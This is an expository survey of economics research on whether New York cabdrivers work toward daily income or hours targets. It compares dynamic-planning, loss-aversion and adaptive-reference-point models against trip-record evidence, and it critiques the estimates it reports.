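| Brooklyn | +$4.61 | −$6.65 |
| Queens | +$10.92 | −$10.40 |
| Bronx | +$14.14 | −$16.48 |
| Newark Airport | +$53.28 | −$25.26 |

After a trip to Newark, like the one on Wednesday in the example above, a driver has just had an excellent hour and faces a bad one, often driving back with an empty cab. Farber's location controls should have picked up some of this effect in 2005, which may partly explain why the income effect shrank when he added the full set of controls.

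### A planner with no target

Buchholz and colleagues argue that such controls can't do the whole job. The value of going on depends on all the later choices the driver might make, and those depend on the value of going on from each later point. They therefore modeled the driver's planning directly, using trips from July 1 to September 3, 2012. After they discarded every shift that contained a suspicious entry, 8.2 million trips by 30,231 drivers remained. The model works as follows:

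1. After each drop-off, the driver knows the earnings so far (r), the hours so far (h), the cab's location and how well the day is paying.
2. A driver who quits receives u = r + θ₁h + θ₂h². The terms in h represent the cost of time. Every dollar counts as one dollar however much the driver has already earned, so nobody in the model has an income target.
3. A driver who goes on draws a fare, a length of time and a new location. The researchers took the probabilities from the trip records, after sorting earnings into 20 bands of about $36, hours into 20 bands of about 47 minutes, and locations into Manhattan, Brooklyn and Queens.
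4. Everyone has to quit by the fifteenth hour. Working backward from there, as in the two-hour example, gives the value V of going on from every combination of earnings, hours and location.
5. A random amount, drawn afresh after each fare, makes quitting or going on more attractive. With the usual assumption about its distribution, P(quit) = exp(u/σ) ÷ [exp(u/σ) + exp(V/σ)], where σ is the scale of the randomness in dollars.
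6. The researchers then searched for the θ₁, θ₂ and σ that best fit the observed decisions. They did this separately for eight groups, defined by day or evening shift, weekday or weekend, and fleet driver or owner-operator.

The formula for P(quit) is the one inverse reinforcement learning uses for a noisily rational planner. With σ at $14.65, the estimate for owner-operators on weekday day shifts, a driver still quits 26 percent of the time when continuing is worth $15 more than quitting.

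The assumed distribution matters more here than in a model of a single decision, because it also affects what drivers expect of their own later choices. In *Semiparametric Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2018) estimated the distribution from the data and tried the method on New York cabdrivers, but they had to fix the form of the utility function in advance. They cite a 2002 result by the economists Magnac and Thesmar that an analyst who leaves the utilities unrestricted can recover them only after fully specifying the distribution of the random amounts. In 2025 they fixed both the distribution and the form of the utility function.

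For those same owner-operators, the model's estimated cost of another hour is $40.73 by the time they quit, when they were earning $36.94 an hour. Across the eight groups, the cost ranges from $40.59 to $59.46 and earnings from $36.94 to $41.26. Drivers therefore tend to quit at about the point where another hour stops being worth its cost. This is reassuring, but the standard errors on the costs are about $15 to $20. The printed coefficients are also puzzling. For the first group, θ₁ is 208.70 and θ₂ is −7.93, so at that group's average shift of 7.9 hours, the formula makes another hour of driving a benefit of about $84, before any fares, instead of a cost. A difference in units or a sign error might explain this.

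Buchholz and colleagues also had to decide how much of the quitting to attribute to chance. Drivers continue after most fares and quit only once a shift, and without a constraint the fitting procedure matched the many decisions to continue and attributed quitting to chance through a very large σ. The researchers added a penalty on high values of σ, so that the model had to explain quitting through the cost of time. This is sensible if drivers mostly quit for reasons, but it means that how far the model treats quitting as a preference depends on the researchers' choice as well as the data.

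The model also assumes that drivers' beliefs match the frequencies in the records. An experienced driver's beliefs may come close, but a new driver has no such information. If some drivers slow down after reaching a target instead of going home, their lower earnings would look in the table like a shortage of passengers. Buchholz and colleagues checked for this and found that, among drivers at the same point in a shift, higher earnings did not predict shorter total hours. They take this as evidence that drivers do not slow down in this way.

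### How much apparent targeting the model reproduces

Buchholz and colleagues then used the fitted model to simulate 69,258 shifts and ran a regression on them like the 1997 one, but without the weather controls. The simulated drivers have no target, yet their estimated wage elasticity was −0.60. The same regression on real shifts from July and August 2012 gave −0.19, or −0.16 with Farber's instrument.

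The simulation undercuts the inference that Camerer and colleagues drew from the sign of the slope, but it does not show how much of real drivers' behavior comes from planning. The simulated slope is three times as steep as the real one, so the model more than accounts for the apparent targeting, and something in real drivers' behavior that the model omits must make their slope less steep. Buchholz and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's simplicity and conclude that the model fully captures the behavioral patterns. A cautious reader might conclude only that it reproduces the slope's sign but not its size. The simulated estimate is also less precise than its standard error of 0.05 suggests, because the instrument takes only 20 sets of values, one for each combination of day type, weekday or weekend, and day or evening shift.

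The model also predicts how these drivers would respond to a raise. In a version that allows for unobserved differences between shifts, a 10 percent increase in one driver's earnings from every trip lengthens the average shift from 7.47 to 8.02 hours, an elasticity of 0.73. For raises of 5 to 25 percent, the elasticity ranges from 0.64 to 0.93, with standard errors of a little under 0.3. So drivers with nearly the same estimated preferences have an elasticity of −0.60 in the regression and about +0.7 in response to a simulated raise.

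Drivers respond less to a raise when every driver gets it. Fares went up 18 percent on September 4, 2012, and Buchholz and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.12 with respect to that change, compared with 0.83 for an 18 percent raise given to one driver. Higher fares put off some passengers and attract more cabs, so drivers spend longer searching for passengers. An observer who knew about the fare increase but not the longer searches would conclude that drivers care much less about money than they do.

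A second pattern in the trip records also looks like targeting. After about eight hours, drivers are more likely to stop if they earned a lot recently than if they earned the same amount early in the shift. Some economists explain this by a target that adjusts gradually to the day's earnings. Buchholz and colleagues suspected that recent high earnings often mean a long trip to a poor location, so they divided income by whether it came from trips ending in neighborhoods with good or bad prospects. In the eighth hour, ten percent more income from trips to bad neighborhoods went with a 45 percent higher chance of stopping, while ten percent more from trips to good ones went with a 16 percent lower chance.

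Their explanation fits the seventh hour less well. In that hour, income from trips to good neighborhoods significantly raised the chance of stopping (elasticity 0.64), but income from trips to bad ones did not (0.12). If poor prospects were the whole explanation, we would expect the reverse. The simulated drivers also become more likely to stop after a good seventh hour, but they show no clear effect in the eighth, when the difference between neighborhoods in the real data is largest.

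Even the result for the eighth hour has another possible explanation. Fleet garages are mostly in Queens, so a driver who takes a late fare there may already be close to where the shift has to end. Stopping then saves an unpaid trip back. This reason doesn't involve a target either, but it is different from expecting few passengers. The simulation provides little evidence about the most extreme trips, because Buchholz and colleagues left out shifts with trips to Newark, the Bronx or Staten Island, which were too few to estimate what happens next.

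They also allow that targeting may be a rule of thumb that happens to agree with the more complicated plan. A driver who quits whenever the day's total passes $250 will often do so just after a long, expensive trip, when the prospects nearby are poor. On those days, the trip record would be the same whether the driver had worked out the value of continuing or only looked at the total.

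## Specifying the target a driver compares earnings with

Trip records list fares and times but not targets, so anyone fitting a model with a target, such as $250, has to say where the target comes from. Blow and Crawford prove that an unrestricted target can fit virtually any choices by setting each day's income target at what the driver earned that day and the hours target at the hours the driver worked. Any other choice would then mean earning less than the income target or working longer than the hours target, and a driver who minds these losses enough would never make it.

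Even modest loss aversion can keep a driver at a target. Suppose an hour's effort costs a driver $20, only gains and losses matter, and losses count double. On a day that pays w dollars an hour, quitting an hour before the target saves $20 of effort but counts as a loss of 2w. Driving an hour past the target earns w, but the extra effort counts as a loss of $40. The driver therefore has no reason to depart from the target as long as w is between $10 and $40. If the target is left unspecified, the model fits any choice of hours at these wages, including ten hours at $15, three at $20 and twelve at $25, or hours chosen at random.

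Even an observer who knows the targets needs a further restriction, which Blow and Crawford call constant sensitivity. It means, for example, that a driver short of the income target trades money against time in the same way whether the shortfall is $10 or $100. Without it, a driver's preferences could change with each new target, and only choices made under exactly the same target could contradict the model.

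### A target that varies at random

Farber (2008), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply*, treated the target as unobserved but limited how it could vary. In the model, each driver has an average target, and the target on a given shift is that average plus a random amount, whose variance is the same for every driver and every day of the week. Farber estimated the averages and the variance from the stopping decisions in the 2005 trip-sheet data. An extra dollar is worth less to a driver who has passed the target, so the chance of stopping should jump at the target.

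In Farber's model, the probability that a driver stopped work rose when earnings reached the target, an increase Crawford and Meng describe as substantial and statistically significant. A sufficiently flexible version of the model also fit the records better than the standard model. But the target varied a great deal from shift to shift, and the estimate of how much it varied had a large standard error.

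If a driver's target averages $200 with a standard deviation of $50, an observer who knows only the average will be wrong about the target by more than $20 on 69 percent of shifts. If the data were consistent with any standard deviation from $30 to $70, that share could be from 50 to 78 percent.

Farber also had trouble reconciling the jump with the pooled records, in which the chance of stopping rises smoothly with income. Variation in the target helps smooth the curve. Suppose the chance of stopping after a fare is 5 percent below the target and 35 percent above it. With the same $50 standard deviation, the average chance of stopping over many shifts is about 10 percent at $150 in earnings, 20 percent at $200 and 30 percent at $250. This ignores drivers with low targets who have already gone home. The more the target varies, the smoother the curve becomes, and the less the target helps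 predict when a driver will stop.

Farber also found that most shifts ended before the driver reached the target. On such a shift, every dollar counts λ times as much as it would above the target, so the driver behaves like someone who has no target and minds effort less. Only shifts that come close to the target or pass it can reveal loss aversion.

In an earlier version, *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (Farber, 2004), Farber wrote that the estimated variation in a driver's target "seriously limits the predictive power" of the model, provided that it reflects real changes in the target and not some other failure of the model. The published paper concludes that the pattern is inconsistent with an important role for targets.

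Some of the variation was probably predictable. Crawford and Meng (2008) used the same records in *New York City Cabdrivers' Labor Supply Revisited* and found that income averaged $198.43 on Fridays and $164.31 on Tuesdays. Drivers who aim for about $200 on Fridays and $165 on Tuesdays would appear in Farber's model to have targets that move at random. Farber controlled for the day of the week, but the controls allowed only the overall chance of stopping to differ by day, not the income at which that chance jumped.

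### A target set by expectations

Kőszegi and Rabin proposed that the target is what the driver recently expected to earn. In response to the 2004 version of Farber's paper, they objected that a target can vary from day to day without being arbitrary. A driver's target is probably near what that driver generally makes in a day, which might be $200 for one driver and $300 for another. The target is higher on a holiday when drivers can expect to earn more.

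Their theory also gives the driver a target for effort. For a driver who earns y and works h hours, with c the cost of an hour's effort, utility is

u = (y − ch) + μ(y − yᵣ) + μ(chᵣ − ch)

where yᵣ and hᵣ are the income and hours the driver expected. The first bracket is consumption utility, and the two μ terms are gain-loss utility. In the simplest version, μ(x) is ηx for a gain and ηλx for a loss, so η sets how much gains and losses matter overall, and λ is the weight on losses, as before.

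Kőszegi and Rabin make three further assumptions about expectations:

- The relevant expectations are those the driver held shortly before the outcome. Someone who learns five minutes ahead that a long-expected $100 isn't coming will still feel the loss.
- Expectations can be a range of possibilities. To someone who expected either nothing or $100, receiving $50 is partly a gain and partly a loss.
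- Expectations have to match what the driver then does. Someone who always quits after eight hours can't have a target of twelve.

If everything turns out as the driver expected, both μ terms are zero. Kőszegi and Rabin show that without uncertainty the driver maximizes consumption utility, as in the standard model, provided that the driver holds the best of the expectations that would come true.

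They work this out for a driver who finishes the morning, learns what the afternoon will pay and decides whether to stay. Suppose η is 1, λ is 2 and an afternoon's effort costs $60. The driver expected $80 from the morning. The afternoon was equally likely to pay so well that the driver would certainly work or so badly that the driver would certainly go home, but it turns out to pay an amount in between. If the morning brought in S dollars less than expected, then under their formula the driver stays if the afternoon pays at least 60 − S/5 dollars.

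After earning the expected $80 in the morning, the driver therefore needs $60 to stay for the afternoon, but after earning only $60, the driver needs $56. If the afternoon pays $58, the driver will work it only after the disappointing morning. Camerer's group attributed this kind of behavior to income targets.

A foreseen raise has no such effect. If the driver expected $100 from the morning and got it, the required afternoon pay is still $60. If the driver knew that the chance of a good afternoon was three in four instead of one in two, the required pay falls to about $49. The driver was then counting on the money and had mostly planned to work, so going home early would be more of a loss.

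A target based on expected earnings makes the theory easier to test than a hidden target does, because it predicts that drivers will work more or the same amount when they foresee a raise. Kőszegi and Rabin point to Gerald Oettinger's 1999 finding that stadium vendors were more likely to show up on days when they could expect to earn more. But the standard model also predicts this, so the finding is evidence against a fixed daily target but not for an expected one.

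Kőszegi and Rabin hoped for a "zero-degrees-of-freedom" method for adding reference points to any standard model, but they acknowledge that someone still has to decide what counts as a recent expectation. Suppose a driver hears on the radio at breakfast that a large conference is in town. If the target was set the night before, the day's high pay is a surprise and the driver may quit early. If it was set after breakfast, the driver expected the high pay and should work at least as long as usual. An analyst who chose between these targets after seeing the driver's hours could explain either result.

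### Stopping at the second of two targets

Crawford and Meng applied this theory to Farber's records. They made consumption utility and gain-loss utility a weighted average, with weights 1 − η and η, and gave each driver one expected income and one expected number of hours in place of a range. Suppose the targets are $150 and 9 hours:

| | Day paying $20 an hour | Day paying $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
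| Time taken to earn $150 | 7.5 hours | 10 hours |
| Income after 9 hours | $180 | $135 |
| First target reached | Income | Hours |
| Second target reached | Hours | Income |

At the start of either day, the driver is short of the income target, so each dollar reduces a loss, while each hour of work only reduces a gain in free time. Money therefore counts for more than usual relative to effort. Between the two targets, money and time are both gains on the $20 day and both losses on the $15 day, so neither gets extra weight relative to the other. Once the driver has passed both targets, more money only adds to a gain, while more work adds to a loss.

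Let K = 1 − η + ηλ be the weight on a loss relative to a gain. If an hour's effort normally costs c dollars, the driver acts as if it cost c/K before the first target, c between the targets and cK after the second. If c is $12 and K is 2, these costs are $6, $12 and $24. At $15 or $20 an hour, the driver therefore works past the first target and stops at the second, which comes after 9 hours and $180 on the $20 day, and after 10 hours and $150 on the $15 day. The wage elasticity between the two days is ln(9/10) ÷ ln(20/15) = −0.37.

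A driver who found the work harder would stop at the first target. If c were $22, the costs would be $11, $22 and $44, and the driver would go home after 7.5 hours on the $20 day and 9 hours on the $15 day. Which target ends the shift depends on whether the driver would want to work past the targets if gains and losses didn't matter, so the theory alone doesn't determine it.

The driver with the $12 cost reaches both targets at the same time on a day that pays $16.67 an hour (150/9). On days that pay somewhat less, the driver works until earning $150, so the elasticity is −1. On days that pay somewhat more, the driver works 9 hours regardless of the wage, so the elasticity is zero. A sample that mixes the two kinds of days can show a moderately negative elasticity even if every driver has firm targets. This is how Crawford and Meng reconcile the negative elasticity reported in 1997 with Farber's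 finding that hours predict stopping better than income does.

### Good starts and bad starts

Crawford and Meng set a driver's income and hours targets for each shift at the driver's average income and hours on earlier shifts on the same day of the week. This stops an analyst from choosing the target to fit the shift. But the targets are noisy, because the data contain only about four shifts for each weekday that a driver worked. A driver's income target for a Tuesday is often the average of only one to three earlier Tuesdays. Crawford and Meng also had to drop each driver's first shift on each weekday, because there was no earlier shift to set a target from. The dropped shifts contained 3,124 of the 13,461 fares.

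They then divided the shifts by whether the first hour had paid more or less than expected and estimated Farber's 2005 stopping model separately for each group. After a good first hour, a driver will probably reach the income target before the hours target. If drivers stop at the second target they reach, hours should predict stopping after a good first hour, and income should predict it after a bad one. The estimates below, which control for driver, weather, location and time, give the increase in the chance of stopping for a driver who has worked eight hours and earned $150.

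| Shifts | One more hour | $100 more income |
|---|---|---|
| Good first hour | 2.8 points, significant | 3.5 points, not significant |
| Bad first hour | 0.5 points, not significant | 3.7 points, significant |
| All shifts | 0.9 points, significant | 2.0 points, not significant |

Crawford and Meng call this reversal powerful evidence for targets, because under the standard model there is no reason for the first hour's luck to change what makes a driver stop. The hours column does support targets. The effect of another hour falls by 2.3 points after a bad start, about twice the standard error of the difference, and tiredness alone wouldn't explain that.

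The income column shows no reversal, since an extra $100 has nearly the same effect after a good start as after a bad one. The effect is significant in one group and not the other because the estimate is more precise there. The contrast also depends on the controls. With only hours and income in the model, the estimates are identical in the two groups, at 2.2 points for another hour and 2.1 for another $100.

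Crawford and Meng's 2008 draft had found the opposite pattern in the same records, with income predicting stopping on good days and hours predicting it on bad days. They took that as support for targets too, since drivers who stop at the first target they reach would produce this pattern. But the draft defined good days by hourly earnings over the whole shift, which depend partly on when the driver stops. For example, a driver who goes home straight after a $50 airport fare has a high average because it leaves out the slow hour that might have followed. By 2011 they thought this had biased the earlier results, and dividing shifts by first-hour earnings is clearly better.

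Still, a model that can fit both patterns gets less support from either one. If noise alone decided whether hours or income was significant in each group, two of the four possible outcomes would count as evidence for targets.

Crawford and Meng also tested directly for a jump in the probability of stopping at each target. With all the controls, passing the hours target raised that probability by 15.5 percentage points and passing the income target raised it by 5.6. When they gave each driver the same targets for every day of the week, the jumps shrank to 3.0 and 2.0 points, though both remained statistically significant. The drop fits their view that drivers' expectations vary by weekday, but it also means the size of the jump depends heavily on how the analyst specifies the target.

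### How much losses weigh

Crawford and Meng next estimated the utility function itself. The records pin down only the product η(λ − 1), not its two parts, and the product is zero if drivers have no targets or don't mind losses more than gains. Adding 1 to it gives K. They allowed separate values for hours and income:

| How drivers form expectations | Hours | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of earlier shifts on the same weekday (baseline) | 1.309 | 0.512 |
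| Averages of earlier and later shifts on the same weekday | 1.886 | 0.299 |
| Baseline targets, with fares forecast from location and time | 0.671 | 0.256 |
| Averages of earlier shifts on all weekdays | 0.188 | 0.111 |

Crawford and Meng describe the estimates as robust. All of them are positive, and a likelihood-ratio test rejects zero at the 1 percent level for both baseline values. But the hours estimate varies tenfold across the table, and the version that fits best, with fares forecast from location and time, gives values about half the baseline. In most versions, the Wald test finds no significant difference from zero. Crawford and Meng prefer the likelihood-ratio test because its result doesn't depend on how one writes the parameters.

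They also used the estimates to predict hours at different rates of pay, with the sample averages of $160 and 7.8 hours as targets. The baseline prediction is 9.58 hours at $16.70 an hour and 7.8 hours at $25.30, an elasticity of −0.49. Those rates are the 10th and 90th percentiles in the data, so the model seems to reproduce the negative relationship between pay and hours reported in 1997.

However, the prediction for slow days doesn't appear to follow from the printed estimates. After 7.8 hours at $16.70 an hour, the driver is past the hours target but still short of $160. Another hour's pay counts 1.512 times its value, or $25.25. The effort of that hour is equivalent to about $11.90 by the paper's formula and counts 2.309 times, or about $27.50. The effort outweighs the pay, so the driver should stop at 7.8 hours rather than continue to 9.58. The extra weights on the two losses cancel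 only if they are equal, as they were in the example with the $150 target.

Crawford and Meng couldn't reject the hypothesis that the two weights are equal, so assuming equality is defensible. But with their separate estimates of the weights, predicted hours stay between 7.8 and about 8.3 across the range of pay, and the elasticity between the lowest and highest pay is zero. The estimated model can explain why hours don't rise with pay, but whether it explains why they fall depends on a difference between the two weights that the data measure poorly.

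Blow and Crawford later reanalyzed the same records without assuming a particular formula for utility or identical preferences across drivers. They kept past averages as targets and scored each model on how well it fit the data, with a penalty for flexibility. Hours targets mattered more than income targets. A model with targets did better than the standard model for a significant fraction of drivers, but neither was clearly better overall. This suggests that pooling the 21 drivers, as both Farber and Crawford and Meng had done, hid real differences between them.

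### A hidden target that moves during the shift

With a longer record of each driver, an analyst can go back to a hidden target and try to estimate how it moves. Petterson (2024), in *Estimation of a Latent Reference Point*, did this with New York trips from 2013, fitting a separate model to each driver who had at least 6,000 recorded trips. A driver who stops with income y and target r receives

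(1 + α)(y − r) below the target, or (1 − α)(y − r) above it

minus a cost that rises with hours. If α is 1/3, a dollar below the target counts twice as much as a dollar above it. If α is zero, the target has no effect on when the driver stops.

The target has two parts. The first is the driver's average final income on shifts that reached the same combination of hours and income, which stands in for rational expectations. The second is an unobserved remainder that starts each shift at zero and can change after every fare. The chance of each change depends on its size and direction, and on where it would leave the target relative to the expected income. Petterson estimated how strongly each of these factors affects that chance, so the target could turn out to follow expectations closely, stay where it was, or do something in between.

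Petterson then took the estimates for one randomly chosen driver and simulated 100,000 shifts. An unexpected $25 after eight hours raised the target by about $31 at first, an increase that later settled at about $20. Going without fares for long enough to miss $25 hardly moved the target. The driver had to miss about $52 before the target fell by as much as the extra $25 had raised it. Luck on the second trip of the shift had almost no immediate effect. These results fit the proposal in Thakral and Tô's *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (2021) that targets adapt to the day's earnings with a lag.

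If the target rises by $31 when income rises by $25, the driver is briefly $6 further from the target than before the good fare and would have slightly more reason to keep working. The early stopping that Camerer's group described requires the target to rise by less than income.

The difference between the effects of good and bad luck may come partly from how Petterson measured expectations. A driver's final income can't be lower than what the driver has already earned, so an extra $25 late in the shift tends to raise the average final income for that point. An hour without fares doesn't force it down in the same way. In another simulation, the target rose by $25 when the extra $25 also raised expected income by that amount, and it didn't move when expected income stayed the same. Petterson concludes that expectations explain much but not all of the target's movement.

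The model also leaves out the cab's location. A driver who goes home after a long, well-paid trip may have no target and just expect few passengers nearby, but in a model with a hidden quantity that moves with recent income, the decision could look like the result of a target. Petterson also assumes that the target can't affect which fares come next. That assumption would be false if drivers became choosier about passengers after passing the target.

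The estimates of α for individual drivers seem to cluster in two groups, one near zero, so some drivers respond strongly to a target and others hardly at all. Petterson restricted α to positive values in advance, so no driver's estimate could show gains counting for more than losses.

### Evidence that could have refuted each specification

| Specification | Assumption about the target | Evidence that would count against it |
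|---|---|---|
| Farber | Varies at random around one average per driver | No jump in stopping at the estimated target |
| Kőszegi and Rabin | Equals what the driver recently expected | Drivers quitting earlier because of high pay they foresaw |
| Crawford and Meng | Equals the driver's past averages for that weekday | No jump at those averages, or the same variable predicting stopping after good and bad starts |
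| Petterson | Starts at the driver's average and moves during the shift | Estimates of α near zero for most drivers |

Kőszegi and Rabin's prediction is the easiest to prove wrong, because it concerns a change in pay that an observer can identify before seeing how long anyone worked. Farber and Petterson both infer the target from the same stopping decisions it is meant to explain. Farber did find the jump in stopping that his model predicts, but a procedure that looks for the income at which stopping rises most will tend to find some rise. The large variance in his estimated target was more informative, because nothing in the procedure required it.

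Crawford and Meng set the target before the shift, using past averages, so the data could have contradicted their model. But such a result would have been hard to interpret. Suppose a holiday falls on a Tuesday, and a driver who expects to make $250 works a long day. An analyst who estimates the income target from past Tuesdays, at about $164, would conclude that the driver earned far more than expected and kept working anyway. The driver might have no target, or might have had one of $250. Past averages also can't separate a target from a habit. A driver who normally works 7.8 hours on Tuesdays because of a child's school day would be more likely to stop at about 7.8 hours, even without loss aversion.

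An outside record of the target, such as the daily cash needs of the Kenyan bicycle-taxi drivers, avoids some of these problems. Dupas and Robinson (2013) concluded that those drivers' targets depended on both expected earnings and cash needs, so a model that used only expectations would have got the target wrong on days when a bill was due.

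## Testing the rival models on the full record of New York trips

By 2008 New York cabs had switched from handwritten trip sheets to electronic records, which gave researchers every fare in the city instead of a few hundred shifts. Farber obtained the records for 2009 to 2013, about 180 million trips a year, and repeated the 1997 analysis on a random two-fifteenths of the drivers. This sample had 8,802 drivers and just over five million shifts, with a shift counted as over when a driver went more than six hours without a fare. As the instrument, Farber used other drivers' average hourly earnings on the same date, calculated from a second sample of about the same size with no drivers in common.

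With controls for the date and a separate intercept for each driver, the elasticities were as follows, all with standard errors of about 0.01:

| Shifts | Using recorded pay | Using other drivers' pay as an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Day | −0.06 | 0.37 |
| Night | −0.15 | 0.63 |
| All, including unclassified | −0.10 | 0.59 |

The electronic records also contain errors, such as trips that end before they start, so Farber relies on the second column. Day drivers usually have to hand over the cab in the late afternoon, while night drivers are freer to choose when to stop. If drivers were stopping at income targets, the elasticity should have been more negative for night drivers than for day drivers, but it was more positive.

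Farber (2015), in *Why Can't You Find a Taxi in the Rain?*, also fitted the stopping model to about 100 million fares, dividing hours and income into ten bands each. The chance of stopping rose steeply with hours but not much with income. In an abstract for the revised study, Farber calls stopping "at best weakly related to income earned".

### Cabs in the rain

Some economists had argued that cabs are hard to find in the rain because drivers earn more, reach their income targets early and go home. Farber tested this by matching rainfall in Central Park with taxi data for each of 43,824 hours. In rainy hours, cabs spent 4.8 percent more time with a passenger but carried passengers 2.4 percent fewer miles, because traffic was slower. Fares depend mostly on distance, so hourly earnings did not change (the estimate is −0.03 percent, with a standard error of 0.2). The number of cabs on the street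 still fell by 7.1 percent.

Rain doesn't raise earnings, so it can't bring drivers to their targets sooner, and the popular explanation fails. Drivers could still have targets, since one who always stopped at $150 would, on average, stop at about the same time in wet and dry weather. Farber thinks drivers go home because driving in the rain is unpleasant, which is plausible, but the records don't measure how unpleasant drivers find it.

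### Expected and unexpected pay

If targets follow expectations, as Kőszegi and Rabin proposed, only unexpected pay should make a driver quit early. Farber therefore estimated how much of the variation in average hourly earnings drivers could have foreseen. The hour, day, week and holidays accounted for 77 percent of it, and lasting changes, mainly the 2012 fare increase, accounted for another 11 percent. Farber concludes that targets could affect drivers' response to no more than the remaining 12 percent of the variation.

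This probably understates how often pay surprises a driver, because averaging across drivers removes each driver's luck. On a typical day, average earnings differed from their predicted level by 3.3 percent, while hourly earnings on individual day shifts had a standard deviation of 22 percent of their mean. Some of that spread reflects lasting differences between drivers and predictable differences between days, but much of it is probably luck.

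Farber also looked at days when average pay was close to what drivers could have expected. On such days, a driver with an expectation-based target should stop work on reaching it and have an elasticity of −1. How close pay has to be to its expected level depends on how strongly the driver dislikes losses. If losses count 1.5 times as much as gains, and the elasticity away from the target is 0.5, Farber's formulas imply a range from about 6 percent below expected pay to 7 percent above. (The working paper prints a wider range, from 15 percent below to 12 percent above, which corresponds to an elasticity of 2 with the lower and upper limits swapped.) Close to nine days in ten fall within the narrower range. Yet on the half of days when average pay was within 1.8 percent of its expected level, the estimated elasticity was +0.38.

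Individual luck weakens this test somewhat. If luck gives a driver's hourly earnings a standard deviation of 15 percent, the driver's own pay falls within the range on only about 35 percent of shifts, even when average pay is exactly as expected. Averaging an elasticity of −1 on those shifts with 0.5 on the rest gives about zero. The estimate of 0.38, with a standard error of 0.03, is still well above zero, so the test is evidence against this kind of target, but weaker evidence than if the predicted elasticity were −1.

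### Differences between drivers and the effect of experience

With this much data, Farber could estimate a separate elasticity for each of about 2,500 drivers who had worked at least 750 day shifts or 750 night shifts. In the 2014 working paper, about 25 percent of the day drivers and 11 percent of the night drivers had negative elasticities. Thakral and Tô give the shares in the published version as one third and one seventh. Very few drivers looked like strict targeters, and only about one day driver in 800 had an elasticity below −0.5. Sampling error spreads the estimates out, so the true share of negative elasticities is probably smaller.

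To study experience, Farber followed 17,076 drivers who first appeared in the records after 2009. Their elasticity was about 0.3 in the second week and 0.7 by the third year. It rose on day shifts and night shifts separately, so a move to nights doesn't explain the increase. The less experienced drivers in the 1997 samples had an average elasticity of about −1, but Farber's new drivers had a positive elasticity even in their first week.

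Drivers who responded less to pay were more likely to quit. Those who quit within 12 shifts had an elasticity of 0.08 over those shifts, compared with 0.20 to 0.23 for those who lasted longer. But the elasticity rose just as clearly among drivers who stayed for more than 28 shifts, so quitting explains little of the increase. Farber concludes that drivers learn to take advantage of well-paid days.

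### When the money came in

Thakral and Tô used the 2013 part of the same records to ask whether it matters when in the shift a driver earned the money. After cleaning the data, they had 5.8 million shifts by more than 37,000 drivers.

They estimated the stopping model separately at each point in the shift. For 8.5 hours, they took the 2.3 million trips that ended within ten minutes of that point and fitted

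P(stop) = αh + β₁y₁ + β₂y₂ + … + β₈y₈ + controls

where y₁ is income from the first hour, y₂ is income from the second, and so on. The controls covered the driver, the time, the weather and which of 195 neighborhoods the trip ended in. Because they repeated this throughout the shift, the effect of each variable could change as the driver worked longer.

Earlier models sorted hours worked into wide bands or assumed a fixed formula for their effect. In a band from eight to nine hours, a driver near the end has usually earned more and is more tired than a driver near the beginning. The model can then attribute some of the effect of hours to income.

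Thakral and Tô (2021) showed in *Online Appendix to Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* that earlier models can estimate income effects where none exist. They simulated drivers who had a 5 percent chance of quitting after each fare, whatever they had earned, and who always went home after the first fare past 9.5 hours. Versions of Farber's 2005 and 2015 models still yielded significant income effects in more than three million trips, while the new method yielded none.

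In the real records, a driver who finished a trip after 8.5 hours stopped 13.2 percent of the time. An extra $26, or 10 percent of the day's income, changed that chance by an amount that depended on when the driver had earned it:

| When the driver earned the extra $26 | Change in the chance of stopping |
|---|---|
| Hours 1 to 3 | Between −0.4% and +0.4%, not significant |
| Hour 4 | +1.0%, not significant |
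| Hour 5 | +3.6% |
| Hour 6 | +4.9% |
| Hour 7 | +7.9% |
| Hour 8 | +10.2% |

These are percentages of the 13.2 percent, so the last row means a rise of 1.35 percentage points. When Thakral and Tô ignored timing, 10 percent more income raised the chance by 3 percent.

A driver with a fixed daily target would respond equally to $26 earned in the second hour and $26 earned in the eighth, so this pattern is strong evidence against fixed targets. A driver with no target should respond to neither, provided that the money doesn't help predict later fares.

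### A target that lags behind earnings

Thakral and Tô explain the pattern with a target that catches up with the day's earnings gradually. It starts at the driver's average income for that day of the week. After each trip,

new target = θ × old target + (1 − θ) × income now expected for the day

Expected income rises when a fare pays more than is normal for that time and place, and falls when it pays less. The target never moves during the shift if θ is 1, and moves immediately by the full amount if θ is 0. Timing matters only when θ is between 0 and 1.

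Their estimate of θ is 0.84, so the target moves about 16 percent of the way after each trip. They calculate that it absorbs about 40 percent of a surprise within an hour and 90 percent within four hours. If a fare pays $26 more than expected, the target rises by about $4 at once, so the driver is $22 closer to it than before the windfall. An hour later the driver is about $16 closer, and after four hours only about $3 closer. A dollar below the target counts 2.6 times as much as a dollar above it, compared with 2.0 times when they assumed a fixed target during the shift.

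In samples of 150,000 decisions, the model with a lagging target fits best, with a log-likelihood of −26,859, followed by the models with a fixed target (−27,061) and no target (−27,295). Statistical tests decisively reject both simpler models, although the lagging target improves the log-likelihood by only 1.6 percent over no target. Adding a target for hours raises it by a further 185 points, nearly as much as the change from a fixed target to a lagging one. Thakral and Tô doubt that an hours target can be told apart from ordinary behavior, since a driver may have promised to be somewhere at the usual finishing time.

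The speed of adjustment also depends on the model. An unexpected $25 late in the shift would at first raise the target by about $4 in Thakral and Tô's model and by about $31 for the driver in Petterson's simulation. Thakral and Tô also show in their appendix that a model without loss aversion could produce the timing pattern, if people give extra weight to whatever stands out and the reference point adjusts slowly.

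### How both sets of results can be true

Farber's elasticity measures whether drivers work longer on dates when everyone earns more. On those dates, a driver has already earned more but can also expect to earn more in the next hour. Thakral and Tô tried to hold expected earnings for the next hour constant and vary only the amount already earned.

That second effect is small. Ten more minutes of work raise the chance of stopping by over 7 percent, so an extra 10 percent of income has about the same effect as four more minutes of driving. Even if all the extra money arrives in the eighth hour, it has the same effect as less than 15 more minutes. Ending an 8.6-hour shift four minutes early cuts hours by under 1 percent, which on its own would give an elasticity of about −0.08. Better prospects on well-paid days could easily outweigh this and produce Farber's +0.59.

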